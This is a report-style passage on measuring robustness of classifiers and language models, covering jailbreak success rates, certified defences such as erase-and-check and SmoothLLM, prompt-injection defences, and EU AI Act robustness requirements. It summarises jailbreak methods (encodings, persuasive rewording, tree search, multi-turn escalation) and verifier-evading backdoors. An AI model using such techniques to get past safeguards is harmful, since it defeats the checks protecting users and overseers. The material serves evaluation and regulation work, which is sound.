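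Automated attacks are weaker for text, however. In image research, a person adapts the attack code, and PGD then finds adversarial examples far better than any human could. Skilled people still outperform automated attacks against language models, and *The Attacker Moves Second* describes its own automated attacks as less reliable than PGD. Surviving an automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a chat model than surviving AutoAttack is for an ordinary image classifier.

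Newer tests of prompt-injection defences show the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that the defences that did best against fixed attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, let through up to 50.0% of adaptive attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on every model, but newly generated attacks got past most defences of this kind at least sometimes.

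Franco tested three of Anthropic's models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five judges agreed.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

An evaluator using only fixed disguises would have estimated Fable 5's failure rate at less than a hundredth of its rate under tree search. The newest of the three models did worst, although Franco used a different attacking model against it, which may explain part of the difference. Part of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search comes from how often Fable 5 gave no reply. On the prompts each model answered, the search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8.

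A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, ran known attacks on eight models with downloadable weights. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, but fell for three of the models. An attacker can always send the plain request, so a model's worst-case safety cannot be better than its safety without an attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these three models may have failed to interpret the disguised requests, or detected the style of the attack and refused. They also found that their automated judges tended to label safe replies unsafe.

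### What certificates for text cover

Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and others proposed in 2023, runs a safety filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and refuses if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions made by deleting up to 20 tokens from the end, one at a time, will be the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, the system is certain to refuse, whatever the added tokens are.

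This takes 21 runs of the filter. If the attacker may insert five tokens anywhere in a prompt, bringing it to 50 tokens, the number of versions to check rises to about 2.4 million. Extra checks also cause false alarms. If each of 21 checks independently flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the system would refuse 19% of them. The guarantee doesn't cover longer additions, rewordings or any request that the filter misses even without added tokens.

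SmoothLLM, which Robey's thesis also covers, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each copy and follows the majority. This works against attack strings that a few typos can break. If an attack has an 80% chance of failing on each copy, a vote over 11 copies stops it 98.8% of the time, but requires 11 runs instead of one. If that chance is 40%, the vote stops the attack only 25% of the time.

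Randomised smoothing for images covers every change within a certified radius, but SmoothLLM's certificate covers only attacks that always fail once k or more characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds, because the success of GCG and PAIR declines gradually as more characters change. It proposes a certificate for attacks that fail with at least a stated probability. That probability comes from measurements of known attacks, so a new attack may fail less often, especially if it relies on meaning rather than exact spelling.

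Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, delete random tokens instead and limit how many tokens the attacker may change. The proof works by counting. If each copy keeps k of the n tokens and the attacker changes r of them, the share of copies that contain no changed token is

C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 100 tokens, 10 kept and five changed, the share is 58%, so the attack can affect at most 42% of the votes. If the model refuses 95% of the copies of the original request, it must still refuse at least 53% after the attack, and the majority holds. With six changed tokens, the proof fails.

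The method needs many runs, and the model must handle prompts with most of their words missing. Cheng and colleagues trained the open-weight model Llama-3 to do this and report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. Usefulness on harmless requests was 94.1%, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters. The certificate doesn't cover a full rewording, which changes nearly every token.

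Interval bounds can certify a model against word substitutions. A developer lists the allowed substitutes for each word, and the verifier passes a box containing all their numerical representations through the network. For a sentence of 20 words with five options each, one calculation covers about 95 trillion versions. It does not cover added words, changes of word order or substitutes that aren't on the list. As with images, the bounds are loose unless the developer trains the network to keep them tight. They also work much better for a classifier that outputs a few scores than for a model that writes long replies.

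The bounds weaken further as a conversation gets longer. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, consider an attacker who makes small edits to each message, five characters in their main tests. If the model stays safe in each turn with probability at least p, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. With p = 0.95, the bound is 60% after 10 turns and 36% after 20.

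Liu and colleagues tighten this bound by grouping similar states of a conversation and by assuming that a safe conversation usually becomes unsafe only gradually. They estimate the probabilities from 100 samples per group, so their figures depend on those samples representing the worst case. They acknowledge that the certificate does not cover attacks on meaning, such as Crescendo, which escalates a request over several messages.

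Some developers build guarantees against prompt injection into the software around the model. CaMeL and ROPE track where each piece of information came from and apply fixed rules to what it may influence. According to *AutoDojo*, rewording an injection cannot defeat such a system if its rules are correct. However, CaMeL often makes a system less useful on ordinary tasks, and rules about outside data do not stop users from asking for harmful content themselves.

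### What developers report instead

No current certificate covers all the refusal behaviour of a frontier model (one of the most capable models available). Such a certificate would need formal descriptions of every way to ask for something harmful and every reply that counts as harmful, and neither exists. Developers and outside testers instead report how often attacks succeed, or how much effort they take.

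Tests of Claude Fable 5 show how much these results depend on the definition of success. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and SC Media reports the outcome. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. 0DIN, a security company, tried its catalogue of known techniques, but its testing was cut short.

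| Tester | What the tester looked for | Result for Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public bounty | Universal jailbreaks | None in about 100,000 attempts; two worked on specific tasks |
| FAR.AI | Universal jailbreaks | None found; estimated cost above $14,000 |
| 0DIN | Known techniques that still work | 11 |
| Franco | Single harmful replies | 620 |

The results are compatible because a model can resist every reusable jailbreak testers try and still give hundreds of harmful replies to individual prompts. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 for $58 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300, so the cost of finding one does separate well-defended models from poorly defended ones. The $14,000 figure is a statistical estimate for attackers who use FAR.AI's toolkit, and FAR.AI says it is not a certificate of safety.

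A low success rate per attempt can also understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a 1.4% chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. Another measure is how long it takes to break a model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours for some models within six months.

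Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, covers single harmful requests, longer conversations, misuse of coding agents and prompt injection. Anthropic reports there that the model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Anthropic has also published a list of the cybersecurity harms that Fable 5's filters are and are not meant to stop, and this list serves as a partial threat model.

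A refusal rate means little without a measure of usefulness, because a model that refused everything would resist every jailbreak. The index that Artificial Analysis launched in *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore scores models both on refusing harmful requests, including under common attacks, and on answering harmless ones.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a shared severity scale for jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The scale grades a jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, the range of tasks it works on and how easily others can use it.

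## What law and technical standards require

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to protect certain AI systems against adversarial examples. That requirement does not apply yet, and the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of protection. Technical standards are supposed to provide the details, but the cybersecurity standard is still a draft, and work on a separate robustness standard began only in August 2026.

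The requirement covers "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on a system's purpose. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, credit scoring, remote biometric identification and safety components for robot-assisted surgery. A CIFAR-10 classifier in a laboratory is not high-risk, but a network of the same design could be if it were part of a surgical robot.

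### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15 places most of its duties on the provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name.

1. Providers must design high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their life.
2. The Commission must encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and other relevant aspects of performance. It has to work with others on this, such as metrology and benchmarking authorities.
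3. Providers must declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics behind the figure, in the instructions for use.
4. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or around it. The Act associates this with robustness and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. If a system goes on learning after its release, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become new inputs.
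5. Systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This is the cybersecurity duty. Where appropriate, it includes measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) divides the article into eight requirements, six on risks specific to AI and two on process and documentation.

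None of the five paragraphs contains a threat model in the technical sense. Paragraph 5 describes the attacker only as an unauthorised third party, without giving a perturbation budget or stating how much the attacker knows about the model. It also does not limit adversarial examples to small changes. It defines them only as inputs designed to make a model err, which covers a sticker on a road sign as well as a pixel change of 8/255.

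Paragraph 5 also covers more than the classifier. It calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, but empirical robust accuracy measures only how often the classifier withstands them. A provider could combine a weak classifier with a good detector of altered images and argue that the whole system is resilient.

Read literally, the cybersecurity duty is stricter than the robustness duty, because systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but simply "resilient" to attackers. The article doesn't seem to require absolute resilience, though, since paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level and paragraph 5 requires solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. No classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard would meet an absolute requirement, as even the best CIFAR-10 network misclassifies more than a quarter of the images under attack.

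The declaration in paragraph 3 covers only accuracy, so clean accuracy might satisfy it. According to *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Article 13, on transparency, also requires the instructions to contain information about robustness and cybersecurity, such as metrics, and about their limitations.

### Two meanings of robustness

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) argue in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act uses "robustness" for unintentional problems and "cybersecurity" for deliberate attacks. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both. On this reading of the Act, what this report calls robust accuracy belongs mostly under cybersecurity.

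| Event | Usual term in machine learning | Term in Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Fog makes a camera system misread a sign | Robustness to natural changes | Robustness |
| A sensor fails and a backup takes over | Fault tolerance | Robustness |
| An attacker alters pixels by up to 8/255 | Adversarial robustness | Cybersecurity |
| An attacker plants false labels in the training data | Resistance to poisoning | Cybersecurity |

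*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) does not follow this division. It describes robustness in Article 15 as a system's ability to keep working as intended when users or third parties deliberately try to get around its safeguards. Article 15's wording fits Nolte and colleagues' reading better, because paragraph 4 concerns faults and suggests backups, while adversarial examples appear only in paragraph 5. The 2026 law that amended the Act also lists poor robustness and vulnerability to third-party attacks as separate risks.

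A system can do well on the cybersecurity duty and badly on the robustness duty, as the adversarially trained networks did in the RobustBench fog test. Paragraph 2, which sets out the Commission's task, names benchmarks for accuracy and robustness but not for cybersecurity. On Nolte and colleagues' reading, an attack benchmark such as AutoAttack would therefore count only as one of the "other relevant performance metrics".

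It is less clear whether paragraph 5 covers jailbreaks. A customer who jailbreaks a chat system has permission to use it, at least at first, and so may not count as an unauthorised third party. Paragraph 5 does not explicitly include users, although the description in *Regulating AI Agents* does.

Even with the terms clarified, the Act does not define the required level of robustness, as Nolte and colleagues point out. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) concludes that the definition of robustness and the related provisions are too vague.

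### Dates and exceptions after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for AI in regulated products. In July 2026, the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the new dates are in Article 113 of the amended Act:

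- **2 December 2027** for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

The amending law gives the late arrival of standards and guidance as one reason for the delay. Another is that member states were slow to set up the authorities that will supervise the rules.

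Some systems can stay on the market without meeting Article 15 even after those dates. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling that model until it significantly changes the design. The discovery of a stronger attack would not end this exemption by itself, because it does not change the design.

Other EU laws can also take the place of parts of Article 15:

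- **Cyber Resilience Act.** A high-risk system that meets this law's essential cybersecurity requirements counts as meeting those of Article 15, but only as far as its formal declaration of conformity covers them. A declaration that covers passwords and software updates would not settle the question of adversarial examples.
- **Machinery.** The amendments move AI in machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules. The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
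- **Other product laws.** The Commission can limit specific duties, including those in Article 15, where a product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

In many cases no outside assessor will check the provider's judgement of what is appropriate. Among stand-alone uses, the Act currently involves independent assessment bodies only for biometric systems. For AI in products, the amending law clarifies that a provider can rely on harmonised standards instead of an outside assessment where the product law allows this. The content of the standards matters more as a result.

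### Models with systemic risk

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and include the models behind chat assistants. The strictest duties apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, far more than any CIFAR-10 classifier has needed.

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, and to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. It has applied since August 2025, and the 2026 postponement of the high-risk rules does not affect it. The article refers to standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, but it does not specify an attack or a maximum success rate. The testing it describes is more like the jailbreak searches in the previous section than like PGD.

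Providers must also give the model an adequate level of cybersecurity, with the emphasis on protecting the model itself, including against theft or copying. *Regulating AI Agents* contrasts this with the Article 15 duty to make a deployed system resist manipulation. A developer could guard a model's weights well and still sell a model that is easy to jailbreak.

Providers can use a code of practice to show how they comply. According to the amending law, however, such codes do not create a presumption of conformity, the legal advantage that comes with a harmonised standard.

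### How a standard gains legal force

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the standards for the high-risk rules. Following a standard is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether each finished standard reflects the Act and, if it does, submits a reference for publication in the Official Journal. A system that complies with the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

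The standards for the AI Act are behind schedule. In October 2025, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional and temporary measures to deliver them by the end of 2026. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, reports that a quality management standard, EN 18286, was out by July 2026 and lists the cybersecurity standard as still in development.

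### The draft cybersecurity standard

Of the draft standards, prEN 18282 relates most directly to adversarial examples. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) presents it as support for Article 15(5). The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC planned to publish the final version on 12 January 2027. In Germany the comment period ran until 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from DIN, the national standards body. The draft is not yet a harmonised standard.

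The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This definition does not specify a norm or define "small", and it is narrower than Article 15, which covers any input designed to make a model err. A separate definition of "model evasion" has no size limit, so it could cover stickers and rotations. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, so it applies beyond image classifiers.

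One chapter is about measures. For adversarial attacks, it has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling them, the same five verbs as in the Act. The chapter on testing covers poisoning, confidentiality and red-team tests, and divides adversarial testing into three tasks:

- identifying the relevant attacks
- designing and running the tests
- stating what the attacker is assumed to know

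These tasks cover much of what researchers call a threat model. They also leave room for adaptive attacks, because the tester identifies which attacks are relevant to the system, and the standard's headings don't name a fixed set.

The chapter ends with less than a page of acceptance criteria, which is probably too short to list pass marks for different kinds of system. According to its scope, the draft provides objective criteria for judging whether a measure achieves its goal, but its introduction gives providers considerable freedom. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, they can use another and justify the choice in the technical documentation. The introduction also states that the document "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks".

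The draft has no normative references (other documents whose content becomes part of the requirements), so it does not require providers to follow any outside standard on formal verification.

### The missing robustness standard

Standards work on the duty in paragraph 4, to withstand errors and faults, is further behind. Accuracy and robustness were originally to share one standard, prEN 18229-2, which DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists with a start date of May 2025. Part 2 now covers transparency, and DIN lists accuracy as a new Part 4. Robustness is now Part 5, a project that began on 4 August 2026 and for which DIN listed no draft that month.

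The change has already made some official advice out of date. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers a non-binding guide to robustness for use until the harmonised standards arrive. The guide directs readers to the old Part 2 as the forthcoming reference.

There are just under 16 months between the start of Part 5 and the first high-risk deadline. In that time, the committee has to draft the standard, collect comments and publish it, and the Commission has to review it. EN 18286 took at most about nine months from the start of its comment period to publication. On the same schedule, a robustness standard would need to go out for comment by early 2027 to be published by December, and even earlier to leave time for the Commission's review.

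### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a three-part series on methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks.

Part 1 (2021) of ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* is a technical report that gives background on existing methods and imposes no requirements on developers.

**Part 2**, published in 2023, covers formal methods, which include the verifiers described earlier. It explains how to select, apply and manage these methods to prove robustness properties. The evaluator still has to decide which property to prove. Separate proofs for changes of 1/255 and 8/255 could both follow the method but would establish very different things.

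CEN and CENELEC opened a project to adopt Part 2 unchanged as a European standard, but their entry for it, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, lists no stage after a review that closed in January 2023. Unless Part 2 is adopted and referenced in the Official Journal, following it does not create a presumption that a system meets the Act.

Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, still a draft in March 2026, describes a statistical methodology that lets an evaluator explore a wide range of inputs and can supplement other kinds of assessment. The methodology suits the Act's robustness duty better than its cybersecurity duty, because random sampling tends to miss the rare inputs that an attacker looks for.

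### Aviation and the NIST taxonomy

The high-risk requirements do not apply directly to AI in aircraft, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes rules under the EU's civil aviation law. The 2026 amendments extend this duty to more articles of that law.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more detailed work on proofs than the Act contains. In 2023, it and Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, released a study of formal methods for machine learning. Their main example was a network that estimates a mechanical bearing's remaining life. A verifier can check whether small changes in the sensor readings could shift such a network's estimate too far. The study is research into how proofs could support the approval of a system, and it does not make them compulsory.

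This approach suits networks with a narrow task and a few measurable inputs, such as those for ACAS Xu. Engineers would find it much harder to write down every acceptable image of a runway for a camera system.

In the United States, NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which Talluri calls the authoritative one, gives developers a shared vocabulary for attacks and defences. It is voluntary guidance, but it addresses the quality of defences more directly than the Act does. It identifies adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the three main kinds of defence that have proved resilient against evasion attacks, which are attacks that use adversarial examples.

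NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning describes the limits of existing defences, including that adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean inputs and that large networks are difficult to verify. NIST recommends testing new defences against strong adaptive attacks but does not set a pass mark.

### No required score, attack or certificate

No law or published standard described here sets a minimum robust accuracy, requires testing with a particular attack such as PGD or AutoAttack, or requires a certificate of robustness.

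| Text | Attacks | Proofs | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Broad types, including adversarial examples | Not mentioned | "Appropriate" |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing, with no method prescribed | Not mentioned | No figure |
| Draft EN 18282 | Broad types; testing starts by identifying the relevant ones | Introduction disclaims guarantees against all attacks | Has acceptance criteria; no figure in its scope or introduction |
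| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Not its subject | Explains how to use formal methods | No pass mark |
| EASA and Collins study | Not its main subject | Explores their use in aviation | No pass mark |
| NIST taxonomy | Catalogues them in detail | Describes their uses and limits | No pass mark |

The European standards could still change this, since the cybersecurity text is not final and the robustness text has not yet appeared. Either would have difficulty setting a single figure. A robust accuracy of 70% at 8/255 may be high for CIFAR-10, but it would mean little for software that sorts job applications, because its inputs are not pixels. A standard could more easily require every provider to state a threat model, test against it and justify the result. Whether an attack score or a certificate would be enough depends on what each can establish about the system.

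## Attack results and certificates as evidence for a regulator

The law sets no pass mark for robustness, so a regulator has to judge each supplier's claim on its merits. It can do this only if the claim is specific enough for someone else to check.

### The parts of a robustness claim

Athalye and colleagues recommend making specific, testable claims, such as that a defence keeps 90% accuracy against maximum-norm changes of 0.031 (about 8/255) by an attacker with full white-box access. To be complete for a regulator, the claim would also need to state which network, images and attack the figure refers to, and who ran the test.

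| Part | What the supplier should state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and arithmetic | The exact weights file, software, hardware and numerical precision | The supplier tests one network and sells another |
| Input population | Where the test inputs came from and who chose them | The supplier leaves out difficult inputs |
| Threat model | The allowed changes, and the attacker's goal and knowledge | Nobody can tell whether a successful attack counts |
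| Quantity claimed | Clean, attacked or certified accuracy, or something else | Readers mistake an upper bound for a guarantee |
| Statistical confidence | The number of inputs and the method's error rate, if any | A result on 50 inputs looks as firm as one on 10,000 |
| Method | The attack and its settings, or the verifier, its version and its time limit | Nobody can repeat the test |
| Tester | Who ran the test, with what access, and who paid | Readers cannot judge how hard the tester tried |

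The first part matters even when the weights stay the same, because backdoored networks like those of Szász and colleagues give wrong labels only in certain computing environments. Retraining also produces a different model. When Mao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with MTL-IBP using three random seeds, certified accuracy at 2/255 averaged 64.00%, with a standard deviation of 0.37 points.

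A stated threat model also protects the supplier. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defence is claimed to resist input changes with a Euclidean norm of up to 1.5, a maximum-norm attack may be useful research but does not disprove the claim. They also allow a defence to rely on a secret, provided that the defender can easily replace it and attackers cannot work it out from the system's answers. Fresh random numbers for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to the network's scores does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected scores from the observed ones.

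A supplier needs to state which quantity it measured because "robustness" has numerous meanings, some only implicit, as Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*. Suppose a supplier reports the average size of the smallest damaging change. In one network, that size is 8/255 for every image. In another, it is 1/255 for half the images and 15/255 for the other half. Both average 8/255, but an attacker limited to changes of 4/255 can cause errors on half the images in the second network and none in the first.

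### Three kinds of evidence compared

Verifiers such as MN-BaB produce deterministic certificates, and randomised smoothing produces probabilistic ones.

| | Attack result | Deterministic certificate | Probabilistic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | The broken inputs are not robust (an upper bound) | No allowed change alters a certified label (a lower bound) | The same, with a stated chance of error per input |
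| What refutes it | A rerun with the same settings that gives a different result | One allowed change that alters a certified label | More false certificates than the error rate allows |
| How it ages | The best known upper bound falls as attacks improve | New attacks make no difference, but a verifier bug can invalidate it | New attacks make no difference, but a flaw in the sampling can invalidate it |
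| Cost | Computing time, plus expert time for an adaptive attack | Often days of computing for 10,000 small images | Thousands of runs per input |
| Access needed | Weights and code for the strongest attacks | Weights and code | Labels for noisy copies of each input |
| How a supplier could flatter it | Use a weak attack or stop it early | Choose a tiny budget or an irrelevant norm | Certify the smoothed classifier but sell the base classifier |

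One counterexample is not enough to refute a set of probabilistic certificates. If each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, a supplier who certifies 1,000 inputs should expect up to one false certificate on average. Five or more would occur less than 0.4% of the time, so finding five would be strong evidence against the claimed error rate.

"Probabilistic" can also describe a much weaker guarantee than a smoothing certificate. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems but may miss rare events. A guarantee that a system works on 99.9% of random inputs has this weakness, because an attacker looks for the other 0.1%. A smoothing certificate covers every change within its radius, and the uncertainty comes only from estimating that radius.

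Deterministic certification can take much longer than training. In Mao and colleagues' timings, training the MTL-IBP network for 2/255 took about 10 hours on one graphics card, and certifying it took about 75 hours, or 27 seconds per test image on average. The supplier has to repeat the certification whenever the weights change.

A regulator who requires working code and weights could save outside testers most of their work. In their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them.

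A supplier can make attack results look better without using a weak attack, by scoring each attack separately. Suppose two attacks each break 20 of 100 images, with no image in common. Accuracy is 80% under either attack alone, but 60% against an attacker who can use both. A supplier who reports the worst single-attack score, 80%, leaves out 20 failures. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as a failure if any attack breaks it, as AutoAttack does, which would give 60%.

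### A choice between two networks

It is hard to choose between two of Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks for perturbations of up to 2/255 in the maximum norm. They have the same architecture, but network A had adversarial training (EDAC) and network B had certified training (MTL-IBP).

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 89.18% | 78.82% |
| Accuracy under attack | 72.42% | 67.69% |
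| Certified accuracy | about 0% | 64.41% |
| Images that survived the attack without a proof, of 10,000 | about 7,242 | 328 |

The strongest true sentence a supplier could file for A is:

> Network A correctly labels 89.18% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. After AutoAttack, which has full access to the network, changes pixel values by up to 2/255, the network correctly labels 72.42%.

The supplier could not truthfully write "at least 72.42% under any attack". For B, the sentence can cover every attack within the budget:

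> Network B correctly labels 78.82% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It labels between 64.41% and 67.69% of the images correctly under every change of up to 2/255 per pixel value, provided the verifier made no errors and the deployed network's arithmetic does not alter the result.

The last condition is necessary because MN-BaB certified B, and Szász and colleagues showed that backdoors triggered by the arithmetic used in deployment can make MN-BaB and other verifiers give wrong results.

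A is probably more robust than B, as well as more accurate. Future attacks would have to break another 801 of A's images before its robust accuracy fell to B's guaranteed level. Three years of stronger attacks broke 300 more of the Madry network's images, and attacks stronger than AutoAttack have broken at most 13 more images for any ordinary adversarially trained network on the RobustBench table. But this prediction relies on attacks having failed to find more adversarial examples, whereas B's lower bound does not.

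The regulator can calculate how much depends on the prediction. Let a be A's true robust accuracy and q the share of inputs under attack. If B achieves only its guaranteed 64.41%, the two networks make equally many errors when

89.18(1 − q) + a·q = 78.82(1 − q) + 64.41q

| A's true robust accuracy | A makes fewer errors if the share under attack is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 50% | 42% |
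| 60% | 70% |
| 64.41% or more | any share short of 100% |

Even if a perfect attacker could make A misclassify every image, A would make fewer errors overall as long as attackers altered less than 14% of the inputs. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to 1.6%. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are very unlikely and their consequences mild.

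A regulator should therefore prefer A where attacks are rare, ordinary mistakes hurt people, and the supplier can retest and replace the network quickly. A is also the better choice if the likely attacks are stickers or rotations, since B's proof does not cover them. B makes more sense for a device that will run for years without updates, if a successful attack would do serious damage and the design actually limits the attacker to changes of 2/255.

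Neither network is safe against an attacker who can choose which image to alter. B misclassifies about a third of its test images, either unaltered or under attack, and an attacker needs only one of them. The operator could run a verifier on each image as it arrives and send uncertified ones to a person, but verification takes an average of 27 seconds per image, so this would suit only slow processes.

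### How sampling error affects reported shares

A supplier may certify only part of the test set to save time. If the verifier certifies 640 of 1,000 randomly chosen images, the share p is 64%, and the usual 95% interval for all images from the same source is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 images, this gives 64%, with a margin of error of about three points. The margin is about nine points with 100 images and about one with 10,000. At B's average speed, certifying 1,000 images takes 7.5 hours.

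Suppose that 677 of the same 1,000 images survive the attack, a share close to B's rate on the full test set. Robust accuracy on those images then lies between 64.0% and 67.7%. Sampling error widens this range for new images. The 95% interval for the share that survives the attack is about 65% to 71%. The evaluator should combine the upper end of that interval with the lower end of the certified one, which puts robust accuracy on new images between 61% and 71%.

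The formula breaks down when the count is zero. Mao and colleagues tried only ten images on network A and certified none, so the formula gives 0% ± 0, but a sample that small cannot rule out a true share of about a quarter.

None of these intervals accounts for a biased choice of images, for adversarial examples that the attack missed, or for a supplier who trains several networks and reports the one that happened to score best. A regulator can reduce the selection bias in the images by drawing the sample itself.

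### Fitting the evidence into an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes it as a hierarchy in which evidence supports narrow claims, and these support a single top claim. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the top claim should name the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions and the acceptable risk.

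Suppose network B sorts pictures from a sealed camera, and the supplier claims that the sorter resists tampering well enough for that use. The argument needs at least five supporting claims:

- Attackers cannot change any pixel value by more than 2/255.
- The network labels enough images correctly under every such change.
- The deployed network behaves as the verifier assumed.
- Pictures from the camera resemble the test images.
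- The rest of the system catches enough of the remaining errors.

The 64.41% certified accuracy supports only the second claim, and only once someone has defined "enough". *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) makes a similar criticism of an earlier proposal, which lists types of evidence without a mathematical argument that they are sufficient. Here the supplier would have to derive the required percentage from the harm errors would cause.

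*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the term "defeater" for a doubt that shows an argument is incomplete. If an inspector found that staff could put stickers on the objects in front of the camera, that would be a defeater for the first claim, but the certificate would still be valid. *E-LENS* (2025) adds that developers must keep updating an assurance case for machine learning as the data and performance change.

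*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also warns against pooling evidence without considering whether the pieces could fail for the same reason. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) cites earlier work showing that different kinds of evidence need not be independent. An attack and a verifier might use the same faulty program to load the images. If that program halved the perturbation budget, the attack would be too weak and the proof would cover too small a region, but the two results would still agree.

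### Requiring proofs for small, well-defined inputs

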